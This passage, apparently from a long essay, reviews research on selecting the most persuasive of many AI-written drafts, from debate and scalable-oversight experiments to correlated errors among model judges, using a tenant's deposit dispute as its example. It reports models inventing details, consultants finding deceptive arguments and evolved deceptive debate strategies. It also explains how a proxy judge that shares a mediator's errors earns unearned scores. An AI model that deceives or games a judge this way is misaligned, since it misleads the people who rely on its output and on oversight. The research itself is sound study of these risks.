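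The trained models beat the originals in 50.1% to 57.5% of comparisons. The table shows how often a GPT-4o checker found false or misleading content in their texts.

| Fault | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in election statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
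| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

In their abstract, El and Zou emphasize relative increases, which look much larger than the absolute changes. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's change from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in a thousand. The test used roughly a thousand products, so a difference that small could easily be chance. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's change from 1.66% to 4.79% on social media, where Llama's rate fell.

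The abstract also combines results from different models. It pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share from Llama with a 22.3% rise in disinformation from Qwen. In that Qwen run, the gain in vote share was 2.4 points.

Even so, faults increased in four of the five categories for Llama and in all five for Qwen. The gain in appeal also carried over to people in the one case El and Zou checked, where participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

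Their examples resemble the density mechanism, because specific details make a text more convincing and a model can invent them as easily as copy them. One trained model said a watch case was silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article reported at least 78.

Qwen's social media posts also illustrate how training can increase a fault more than selection can. Choosing the better of two drafts can at most double the rate of any fault, but training on the winners multiplied the rate of disinformation by 2.4. That is roughly 41 posts containing disinformation, where doubling would give 34, and chance could explain the difference because the counts are small.

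### Persuasive text and correct decisions

A more persuasive statement can help a judge reach the right decision if it argues for the correct side. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a quiz that paid people for correct answers. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for success, argued for one of two possible answers to each question.

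Quiz takers chose the correct answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it and 85.1% when a human did. They chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% when a human did. If persuaders argue for the wrong answer half the time, replacing the humans with Claude lowers the share of correct answers by about 3.4 percentage points, partly because people already followed humans' correct advice most of the time, which left little room for improvement.

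Liu and colleagues compared different persuaders rather than different drafts by the same persuader, and nobody argued the other side. An opponent's reply could reduce the harm, and researchers have tried to show this in experiments on debate.

### Is there a turning point?

The political experiments measured accuracy only without selection and with 12 candidates per turn, which is too few points to show where accuracy starts to fall. Both of the invented curves below match the measured 2.22-point drop at 12 candidates. In the first, accuracy falls in proportion to the expected top score. In the second, it follows Gao and colleagues' formula and peaks at two candidates.

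| Candidates per turn | Steady fall (percentage points) | Rise, then fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.8 | +0.9 |
| 4 | −1.4 | +0.3 |
| 12 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| 64 | −3.2 | −7.6 |

Someone who wanted to keep a draft accurate would stop at one candidate if the first curve is correct and at two if the second is. The measured result is consistent with both curves.

The Old Bailey experiment comes closer to showing a curve, because Wei and colleagues tracked fabrication during training. Fabrication increased throughout, which suggests that accuracy fell from the start instead of improving first. But they measured it over training steps, which can't be converted into numbers of drafts.

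Accuracy is also only part of true quality, so a statement with more relevant evidence may be better overall despite an extra error. In the earlier calculation from average conversations, selection added about five accurate claims for every two inaccurate ones. If one false claim does more harm than two or three true ones do good, quality had already fallen at 12 candidates. That could easily be the case for the tenant, since a single photograph of the carpet would cast doubt on everything else in the statement.

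The effect on accuracy may also depend on how the proxy judge measures persuasiveness. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ranked the same 15 models using nine automated measures. Among the eight measures that were reliable, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.25. The study ranked models, not drafts, but a relationship between selection and accuracy found with one scoring method may not hold for another.

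Researchers could trace the curve for deposit claims by extending the earlier test on 2,000 statements to count the unsupported claims in each one.

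## Does it help the judge when both sides select their drafts?

If the landlord in the deposit dispute also uses a writing assistant, the judge reads the best of many drafts from each side, and either statement may expose what the other leaves out. In the most detailed experiment, more selection made judges more accurate when two opponents argued and less accurate when one side argued alone. Later studies of selection among up to four drafts found little effect either way.

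### Arguing about a story the judge cannot read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues studied whether debate can help a judge who knows less than the debaters. They ran their experiments between November 2023 and January 2024, so even the strongest model they used, GPT-4-Turbo, is now several generations old.

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test, and were about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. Each question had two possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The judge never saw the story. In a debate, two models that had read it argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In a consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask it questions.

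For each argument, the models wrote up to 32 versions. GPT-4-Turbo, which had not seen the story either, estimated how likely a judge would be to side with each version if the opponent merely claimed to be right. The researchers kept the version with the highest estimate. GPT-4-Turbo was also the main model judge. With 16 versions in each of three rounds, the KL divergence is at most 5.5 nats, about the same as for picking one of 670 complete sets of arguments.

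Two rules limited how much debaters could exploit the judges by selecting drafts. The model judges favoured longer arguments, so the researchers generally rejected debate arguments outside 70 to 150 words. Software also checked every quotation against the story and labelled it verified or unverified, and the researchers told the judges to trust only verified quotations.

The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer when GPT-4-Turbo argued with best-of-16 selection.

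| Judge | No help | One consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

To study the effect of selection, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters, which were versions of four models with different numbers of drafts or with a step that revised the argument after criticism. They rated each debater's persuasiveness with Elo, a chess rating system that estimates skill from wins and losses. They then had copies of the same debater argue against each other on new questions. The judge found the correct answer more often when the debaters had higher ratings.

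With consultants, the trend reversed. As the number of drafts rose, consultants who defended the wrong answer gained more than those who defended the correct one, and the judge's accuracy fell.

The gain in persuasiveness levelled off beyond 16 drafts. GPT-4-Turbo with 32 drafts won only 49.5% of its debates against the same model with 16. But the researchers had raised the temperature, which makes a model's output more varied, from 0.8 to 1.0 for the 32-draft version. They suggest that the arguments may have become too varied to improve further, so the result does not show that gains must stop at 16 drafts.

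The human results are better evidence that having an opponent helps the judge than that selection does. The main human test used 16 drafts throughout, with no comparison group that used a single draft. Across that test and the pilots before it, people judged 86% to 92% of debates correctly when they read a finished transcript and asked no questions. The first pilot used no selection, so human judges evidently did well without it. But the pilots also differed in their questions and models, so comparing them doesn't show how much selection contributed.

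### Why an opponent might change the effect

Khan and colleagues' explanation is that the truth is easier to defend when someone is attacking it. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. An opponent who has read the story can quote the passage that a false account leaves out.

A lone consultant doesn't face that risk. Developers had already trained these models to be helpful and honest, so the models argued well for correct answers and poorly for wrong ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that selection therefore helped more when the consultant argued for a wrong answer, partly because it gave the model a chance to find deceptive approaches. When human judges got a consultancy wrong, the most common cause was that they had failed to draw out the key evidence (74% of cases). When they got a debate wrong,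 it was that the correct side had chosen poor quotations (67%).

The replies may matter less than this explanation suggests. Model judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds, and in the first round neither debater had seen the other's argument. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the judge reading two opposing statements with evidence, whether or not the two sides respond to each other.

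Equal selection can also help by reducing the role of luck. The numbers below come from an invented example in which the judge's ratings of each side's drafts have a standard deviation of one point, and the correct side's drafts rate one point higher on average. Each side files the draft the judge would rate highest, and the judge then sides with the higher-rated statement.

| Correct side's drafts | Wrong side's drafts | Correct side wins |
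|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 76% |
| 16 | 16 | 90% |
| 64 | 64 | 94% |
| 64 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 64 | 11% |

When each side writes one draft, the correct side loses about a quarter of its cases because its draft happens to be weak or the opponent's happens to be strong. Selection improves both sides' drafts by the same amount on average and makes such mismatches rarer, so the judge's decision depends more on the difference in merit.

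The same example gives the opposite result for a lone consultant. If the judge believes any statement that rates above the midpoint between the two averages, it is right 69% of the time with single drafts and only 50% with best of 16, because a consultant with a false answer almost always has at least one draft that passes. Neither calculation includes a reply.

This benefit depends on the ratings of the two sides' drafts varying about equally. If the wrong side's ratings varied twice as much, best of 16 would raise its rating by 3.5 points and the correct side's by 1.8. The correct side would then win about 26% of cases, compared with 67% when each side writes one draft. Khan and colleagues found that the scoring model's ratings varied more for the wrong side's arguments. Accuracy still rose, so either the difference was small or something else in the debates, such as the verified quotations,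 helped the correct side.

### What verified quotations contributed

To test the effect of quotations, Khan and colleagues ran debate and consultancy with only quotations, with only the models' own arguments, and with both. GPT-4-Turbo both argued and judged, and every version used best-of-16 selection.

Judges were less accurate in both formats when the models could not use quotations, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Judges were most accurate when they saw only quotations, and adding the models' own arguments helped the wrong side.

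This fits the idea that an opponent helps mainly when the judge can tell whose evidence is real. A judge who can't see the story or check the evidence would have to choose between two confident accounts of what happened in it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results are limited to debates with verifiable evidence, since a debater could otherwise invent a story in which the wrong answer is right.

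The labels also affected which drafts won. The software checked the quotations before the scoring model read them, so the model saw a warning on any draft with an invented quotation. Debaters that used selection or revision included more verified quotations on average, so in this experiment selecting for persuasiveness partly meant selecting for accurate evidence.

With an early prompt, the model judge was about equally accurate whether the quotations carried verified or unverified labels. It began to discount unverified quotations only after the researchers explained the labeling system more explicitly in the prompt.

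The tenant's proxy judge has no such labels, so it may rate an invented quotation from the lease as highly as an exact one, and selection then doesn't favour the real one. The quotation test shows that judges do worse without verified quotations. But every version in the test used 16 drafts, so it doesn't show whether going from one draft to 16 without verified quotations would still help judges or start to hurt them.

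### Do the results hold on other tasks?

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran a much broader comparison, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the others, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge and debaters had the same information. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of different strengths judged.

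Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy across the tasks. Using the best of four drafts instead of a single draft made debaters more persuasive, but it did not make judges significantly more accurate.

The weaker result may reflect how the researchers selected arguments. Kenton and colleagues had the debating model pick the most persuasive of its own four arguments, whereas Khan and colleagues used the judge model's ratings to pick from 16. Choosing from four applies much less selection. Khan and colleagues also found that accuracy was lower when a model other than the judge selected the arguments.

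Kenton and colleagues also compared five debaters of different skill, using only opening arguments. More persuasive debaters led to somewhat more accurate verdicts when the judge could not read the article. On tasks where the judge and debaters had the same information, skill made little difference to accuracy, perhaps because the judge could work out the answer without the debaters. The deposit dispute is more like the tasks with a hidden article, since the mediator has never seen the flat.

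In those experiments, the researchers assigned each model a side. Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the model defended the answer it would have given itself, which is closer to a tenant who sincerely believes the carpet was clean. A lone consultant convinced the judge about as often when it was mistaken as when it was right. When an opponent argued back, the judge caught far more of the mistakes but also sided somewhat less often with models that were right. An honest tenant who is right is therefore somewhat less likely to win when the landlord also argues, while one who is mistaken is much less likely to win.

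### Strategies evolved to win or to inform

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, selected debating instructions rather than individual arguments. They began with 35 strategies in seven families, including logic, emotional appeal and deception. Two copies of a Qwen2.5 model debated QuALITY questions, and a third acted as judge. After each of 20 generations, the worse half of the strategies in most families dropped out, and a model wrote new variants of the rest.

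In one version of the experiment, Reedi and colleagues rewarded each strategy for winning, whether or not its answer was correct. In the other, they rewarded pairs of opposing strategies when the judge reached the correct answer. They then compared the judge's accuracy on the training questions with its accuracy on new ones.

They tested three model sizes with 3 to 100 training questions. In 10 of the 12 combinations, the strategies rewarded for winning had a smaller gap between training and new questions. The largest difference was 13.9 percentage points, with the smallest model and only three training questions. With 100 questions, the gaps were less than three points under both rewards.

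A strategy that does equally badly on old and new questions has no gap, so a small gap doesn't show high accuracy. Reedi and colleagues also report that the strategies rewarded for winning were often at least as good as the others on new questions. So rewarding persuasion did not generally leave the judge worse informed, at least when both sides used strategies developed in the same way.

In a run with 100 questions, however, the logical strategies led for most of the experiment, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. The evolved deceptive instructions told debaters to present themselves as leading experts and to stress how many people agreed with them. Reedi and colleagues' published instructions for debaters and judges mention no check on quotations, so a debater risked little by inventing support. The researchers conclude that developers should not optimize for persuasion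 alone.

### Resolving disagreements instead of debating

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced debate with a process modelled partly on mediation. Two expert models that had given different answers exchanged their reasoning for up to five turns. At each turn they identified where they disagreed, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model then chose the final answer. The test used 620 difficult questions, mostly scientific and academic, on which exactly one of the two experts was right.

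| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Two experts argue independently | 57.0% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

The judge did worse after a debate than after reading two independent arguments, which is further evidence that replies don't always help. The judge was weak, and the replies seem to have confused it. With a stronger judge, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution.

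Jiang and colleagues tested selection separately, on 126 science questions. One expert wrote one, two or four candidate messages per turn, and the other wrote a single message. The second expert's model chose the first expert's most persuasive candidate, under instructions to ignore whether it was true. The table shows how often the judge was correct.

| Candidates per turn | GPT-4o selects | Claude Sonnet 4 selects |
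|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| 2 | 71.4% | 69.0% |
| 4 | 70.6% | 66.7% |

The largest difference from the single-draft result is five questions. With only 126 questions, each percentage has a standard error of about four points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. Still, the test suggests that a small difference in the number of drafts is not disastrous when both sides are trying to find the truth.

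The experts in this study ended up agreeing in at least 96% of cases, and the judge nearly always accepted their shared answer, so a persuasive message worked mainly by changing the other expert's mind. Parties to a dispute, such as a landlord who wants to keep the deposit, usually have little reason to change their minds. The debates in the study used no selection, so it can't show whether selection would have improved them.

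### When one side writes 64 drafts and the other writes one

All the encouraging results for debate come from matches between sides with equal or similar resources. The closest evidence on unequal numbers of drafts comes from Khan and colleagues' tournament, in which some debaters faced copies of the same model that used fewer drafts. GPT-4-Turbo judged these matches.

| Debating model | Drafts per argument | Debates won by the side with more drafts | Minimum it won when defending the wrong answer |
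|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16 against 1 | 77% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4 against 1 | 62% | 24% |
| Claude 2.1 | 4 against 1 | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 16 against 4 | 53% | 7% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. Each side defended the correct answer in half its debates, so its overall win rate is the average of its rates when right and when wrong. GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts won 77% of its debates overall, so even if it won every debate in which it was right, it must have won 55% of those in which it was wrong.

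At least for this model, the correct side lost more than half of the debates in which it had only one draft per argument and its opponent had fifteen more. Adding an opponent therefore does not protect the judge if that opponent has done much less selection.

The advantage was smaller between versions of GPT-4-Turbo, but even the lower of the two budgets there was four drafts. Frontier models may also gain less from selection because their drafts vary less, as Hackenburg and colleagues suggested for political persuasion.

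No published experiment seems to have tested 64 drafts against one. In the invented example above, the correct side wins only 11% of the time when it has one draft and its opponent has 64. That probably exaggerates the effect. In the example, a side with 16 drafts would win 87% of debates against a side with one, while GPT-3.5-Turbo won 77%. Real judges don't follow the proxy's ratings as exactly as the example assumes, and a clear photograph could matter more than any choice of wording.

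Cost is unlikely to cause such a gap, but a company that lets hundreds of flats has more reason to set up the software than a tenant with one deposit at stake. Parties who are often in disputes could therefore gain a steady advantage over people who have never heard of the technique.

### When nobody can check the evidence

A mediator can check only some of the facts in a deposit dispute. A program could compare a quotation with the lease, as Khan and colleagues' software compared quotations with the story. It could not check what the landlord promised at the viewing, or whether a stain was already there when the tenant moved in if nobody photographed it then.

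Selection on both sides could work for the lease roughly as it did in the debates, as long as the proxy judges and the mediator all know which quotations are genuine. But each side's assistant would also look for the most convincing account of the conversation at the viewing, and neither side could prove the other wrong. The quotation test suggests that judges do worse in this situation, but researchers have not tested it with different numbers of drafts.

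The other side's statement may still help by showing the mediator that the fact is in dispute. With only the tenant's account, the mediator might accept that an undocumented promise was made. The prosecutors in the Old Bailey experiment faced no opposing statement.

### When neither side is simply right

The debates about stories each had one correct answer and one wrong one. In the deposit case, the tenant might owe $600 for the carpet and be entitled to the other $1,200. Each side can then exaggerate in its own favour, and selection has no correct side to help.

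If the sum a mediator proposes depends on the difference in persuasiveness between the two sides' drafts, equal selection should roughly cancel out. Suppose that one standard deviation of persuasiveness moves the proposal by $100 and that both sides' drafts vary equally. If each side writes only one draft, chance differences between the drafts would give the proposal a standard deviation of about $141. If each side picks its most persuasive draft from 64, this would fall to about $64. If one side picks from 64 and the other writes only one, the proposal would move by an average of $234 towards the side that selected. These dollar amounts are invented, and no study in this literature has measured a negotiated or proposed sum.

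Equal selection also wouldn't correct an error that affects both statements. If the tenant claims the flat was spotless and the landlord claims the whole carpet needs replacing, a mediator who splits the difference could reach a fair figure by accident, but the average of two selected exaggerations need not be close to the truth.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether selection by both sides helps the judge when a dispute has no correct answer. Four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. Because the questions had no correct answers, the study could measure which side won but not whether the judge was right. It also did not vary the number of drafts.

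The models were more persuasive when they defended the view they had consistently expressed before the debate. An assistant might therefore write slightly less convincing statements for a party whose position conflicts with the view its model expresses, even if both parties choose from the same number of drafts.

When the debaters took turns, the judge also favoured the one who spoke second and could answer without facing a reply. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between debates with alternating and simultaneous turns, so the effect may depend on the questions or the judge. In a mediation, a party that sees the other's statement before filing its own could also generate 64 replies and file the one that scores best.

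## Does a high score from the party's own model carry over to the actual judge?

Much of a high score carries over, because two capable models tend to judge texts by similar standards and make some of the same mistakes. The draft the tenant's proxy judge picks is probably better than average, but the proxy probably overrates it too. If the mediator overrates the same features, the tenant benefits from that error as well as from the draft's quality.

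### Quality, shared error and each judge's own error

A simple model splits each judge's score for a draft into three parts:

proxy judge's score = quality + shared error + proxy judge's own error

actual judge's score = quality + shared error + actual judge's own error

Shared error is a mistake that both judges make about the same draft, such as giving too much credit for a stock legal phrase. Each judge also makes errors of its own, for instance if only the proxy judge favours numbered lists. The parts of a score are independent of one another and average zero across the tenant's drafts. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) similarly models judges' scores as the result of true quality and shared influences such as length and style.

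The draft with the highest total score wins, so it is usually above average on all three parts of that score: quality, the error the proxy judge shares with the mediator, and the proxy judge's own error. The proxy judge's own error stops mattering once the tenant files the statement, because the mediator doesn't make that mistake. Quality and shared error still affect the mediator's judgment.

If every part of the score follows a normal curve, each contributes to the winner's lead in proportion to its variance, as in the noise model for a single judge. Suppose quality has a variance of 1, and shared error and the proxy judge's own error each have a variance of 0.5. The proxy judge's score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41 points. The best of 16 drafts should score 1.77 standard deviations, or 2.50 points, above average. Quality accounts for 1.25 points of that lead,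 and the two errors account for about 0.62 points each.

The mediator's score therefore rises by 1.87 points when quality has risen by only 1.25. A third of the tenant's gain before the mediator is unearned. In general:

unearned share = Var(shared error) / (Var(quality) + Var(shared error))

This formula does not include the number of drafts. The mediator's score rises by 1.09 points with four drafts and by 2.49 with 64, but a third of the gain is unearned in both cases.

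The unearned share of the gain depends heavily on how accurate the judges are. In the example, each judge's score correlates with quality at 0.71, about the same as GPT-5.2's in Landesberg's tests. If both judges had GPT-5's correlation of 0.27 and still shared half their error variance, 86% of the gain would be unearned.

### When the unearned share grows

The unearned share grows with the number of drafts only if the errors have unusual tails. Suppose the shared error comes from a single legal phrase that appears in 1% of drafts. The phrase adds nothing to quality, but both judges give ten extra points for it. Quality and each judge's own error are normally distributed, each with a variance of 1.

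| Drafts (n) | Gain in quality | Gain from the phrase | Unearned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 30% |
| 16 | 1.07 | 1.39 | 56% |
| 64 | 0.93 | 4.64 | 83% |

The shared error here has a variance of about 1. If it were normally distributed with that variance, the unearned share would be 50% for any number of drafts. With the rare phrase, the share starts lower and rises as the number of drafts grows and the phrase becomes more likely to appear. The ten-point bonus is deliberately extreme, but a smaller one would produce the same pattern more slowly.

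A party or mediator can't find the unearned share by checking whether the two judges agree. In the normal example, the judges' scores have a correlation of 0.75. The correlation would be the same if quality had a variance of 1.5 and the judges shared no error, but then the whole gain would be earned. Zhao and colleagues deal with this by assuming that quality is the strongest influence the judges share, or by using a small set of human ratings.

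Reference ratings can have the same biases as the judges. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) proposes a way to measure that overlap, which assumes that a single common factor links the judges' errors. Every real panel of judges in the study failed a preliminary test of that assumption. The three-part model is therefore a simplification, since real judges may share a bias toward length with one model and a bias toward confident wording with another.

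### How alike are models' mistakes?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the overlap on multiple-choice questions. They calculated how often two models would choose the same option, right or wrong, and compared this with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

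Zero means the models agree no more than independent models would. The correction is needed because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance.

Nine models then judged other models' written answers to the same questions without seeing the correct answers. The more similar a model was to the judge, the more of its answers the judge accepted, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from a small model of its own family and 67% from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model was nevertheless more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

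This favouritism could help even a tenant who doesn't select among drafts. If the writing assistant and the mediator use similar models, every draft gets roughly the same bonus, so the bonus doesn't change which draft wins but does change how the statement compares with the landlord's. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, estimated the bonus for four families of open models by comparing different judges on text from the same family. Judges favoured their own family's text by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

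Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, a tenant could find a good stand-in for the mediator without knowing which company's model the mediator uses.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend with a simpler measure. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions both got wrong. The average was 60% among 71 models on one public leaderboard, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. On the first leaderboard, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when the models had the same provider, and more than 5 points higher for an increase of one standard deviation in one model's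 accuracy.

A proxy judge from a different company may still make the same mistakes as the mediator. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

### From matching answers to scoring errors

The three-part model needs a slightly different quantity, the correlation between two judges' scoring errors. In the worked example, this correlation is 0.5 because half of each judge's error variance is shared.

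Kim and colleagues came close to measuring this for job applications. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the pairs by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. This probably overstates the error the models share, because a mistake in the human rating would count as an error for both.

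*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a more reliable reference, the majority view of 100 people. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. It was only slightly higher for models from the same family than for others (0.44 against 0.39), and the highest was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average to 0.46.

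Model family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for e-commerce products, where the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open models provided as much independent evidence as 3.5 unrelated judges, which implies an average correlation of about 0.2 under the usual formula.

The table applies some of these figures to the worked example with 16 drafts. Quality rises by 1.25 points in every row.

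| Correlation between the judges' errors | Rise in the actual judge's score | Unearned share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0% |
| 0.20 | 1.50 | 17% |
| 0.39 | 1.74 | 28% |
| 0.50 | 1.87 | 33% |
| 0.65 | 2.06 | 39% |
| 1 | 2.50 | 50% |

Two problems make it hard to choose a row for the deposit dispute. The first is that Kohli's figure covers only whether each judge was right or wrong, so it understates how closely their errors are related. If a continuous, normally distributed error lay behind each verdict, a correlation of 0.39 between right-or-wrong outcomes would imply one of about 0.6 between the underlying errors. The second is that all of these studies compared errors across different questions, products or applicants, while the tenant's drafts all concern one case. Landesberg found that a judge's agreement with the reference scores was much lower within a prompt than overall, and the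 correlation between two judges' errors could also be lower among drafts of a single case. There appear to be no published figures for this.

### Do different kinds of judge make different mistakes?

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether a judge with a different design makes different mistakes. They compared three language-model judges with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing an explanation. All five applied the same criteria to 5,003 human-labeled items, including student essays, chatbot replies and dialogues.

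The researchers took each decision model's 84 most confident mistakes on graded criteria and checked how the three language models had marked the same items. For the first decision model, Jev, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated the mistake, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the second, Perplexity's Decider, 86.5% did, compared with an expected 47.9%. The judges also agreed more with one another than with the human labels.

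Some of these "mistakes" may be reasonable readings. Several people had rated the items in 72 of the confident Jev errors, and they had disagreed among themselves on 62 of those. The raters may also have followed conventions that weren't in the written criteria.

Jev and the language models also tended to give lower marks than people did, whereas best-of-n benefits from mistakes that raise a score. Harshness applied equally to all drafts does not affect which one wins. But if both judges are too harsh on short answers and less so on long ones, the proxy judge will pick a long draft and the mediator will prefer it too.

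### Experiments with a second judge

These studies measured errors on unselected texts. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had one model choose among 4 to 40 answers to medical and science questions and a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, grade the chosen answer. Choosing improved the grade over that of a single answer in all 32 combinations of question set, writer, judge and number of answers. The average gain was 7.8 points out of 100 with four answers and 17.2 with 40.

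The gain thus grew by a factor of 2.2, close to the 2.1 that a normal curve predicts for the expected top score. The share of the gain that carried over showed no sign of falling as selection increased. However, both judges saw the same question-specific marking criteria, which a disputant may not have, and one of the two selecting judges was a smaller model from the grader's own family. Without human grades, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from better answers and how much from preferences the judges share.

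Unearned gains carried over in Zhou's experiments on checkable answers, where wrong answers optimized to convince one judge also became more convincing to judges from other model families.

*Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to a legal dispute. Four models answered open questions from Swiss university law exams, and two judge models scored the answers from 0 to 100. Qwen3-32B, which was also one of the four answering models, was a more lenient judge than DeepSeek-V3.

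Elganayni and colleagues optimized the instructions given to each answering model over six rounds, separately with each judge's feedback. In each round, the model reviewed answers that had scored worse than before, identified what had gone wrong and rewrote its instructions. The best-scoring version went on to the next round. The researchers then tested the final instructions on 2,541 new questions with both judges. The table shows the gains in points over the original instructions.

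| Answering model | Tuned to lenient, marked by strict | Tuned to strict, marked by strict | Tuned to strict, marked by lenient | Tuned to lenient, marked by lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.17 | 3.40 | 2.31 | 5.45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.50 | 2.79 | 1.00 | 4.20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.92 | 4.72 | 3.21 | 6.51 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.06 | 5.97 | 5.77 | 6.74 |

Every set of instructions raised scores from the judge it wasn't tuned to. Instructions tuned to the lenient judge raised the strict judge's scores by 3.5 to 12.1 points, while those tuned to the strict judge raised the lenient judge's scores by 1.0 to 5.8 points. For three of the four models, tuning to the lenient judge raised the strict judge's scores more than tuning to the strict judge did.

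Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the judges' feedback. The strict judge's feedback criticized things that answers included, which led to narrow prohibitions and rules that fitted only particular cases, while the lenient judge's feedback identified what was missing, which led to general advice about structure. This is plausible, but the experiment used only two judges and one optimization run per combination, so it can't separate the effect of leniency from that of other differences between the two models.

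The three-part model doesn't fully explain these results. If the two judges use the scale equally, part of any gain with the proxy judge should fail to carry over. Yet two language models gained more with the strict judge than with the lenient one used for tuning. The strict judge may have deducted more for the faults that the new instructions fixed.

The tenant's assistant would choose among drafts instead of changing the model's instructions. New instructions change every answer the model writes, including the average quality, while best-of-n picks one answer from those the model would already write. Good instructions can also improve answers to thousands of later questions, so their gains depend on general habits. The choice among 16 deposit statements can depend on details that matter to only one judge, so less of the gain in score may carry over to the actual judge.

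The study also has no independent measure of legal quality. The researchers read the answers to ten questions with the largest score gains and found them more detailed and legally plausible than the originals. All the improved answers were also longer. Better legal analysis and a shared preference for length could both have contributed to the gains, and ten of the most improved cases are too few to separate their effects.

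### The best proxy for winning

For judges of a given accuracy, making the proxy judge more like the actual one does not improve the filed statement. In the table of error correlations, the statement's quality rises by 1.25 points whether the judges share all of their errors or none. The party's score from the actual judge is twice as high when they share all of their errors as when they share none, and the whole difference comes from the actual judge overrating the statement.

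This gives a party a reason to prefer a proxy that shares some of the mediator's errors to a better judge of quality. From 16 drafts, a perfect judge would pick a statement 1.77 points better than average, raising the mediator's score by the same amount. The imperfect proxy in the worked example picks a statement only 1.25 points better but raises the mediator's score by 1.87. The proxy raises that score more than the perfect judge does whenever the correlation between its errors and the mediator's is above √2 − 1, or about 0.41, which is close to Kohli's average for models from different companies.

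Similarity to the actual judge can also make up for having far fewer drafts. Suppose the tenant chooses among 16 statements using a near-copy of the mediator, whose errors correlate with the mediator's at 0.9. The landlord's proxy judge is equally accurate but comes from another model family, and its errors correlate with the mediator's at 0.34. If both sides' drafts are equally good and equally varied, the landlord needs about 100 drafts to get the same score from the mediator as the tenant, even though the landlord's chosen statement would then be half a point better in quality.

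A party comes closest to a perfect copy of the judge when the provider offers the judging model itself, as the American Arbitration Association nearly does with its Resolution Simulator. The proxy judge's error is then mostly random variation between runs, which the party can reduce by averaging the scores from several runs.

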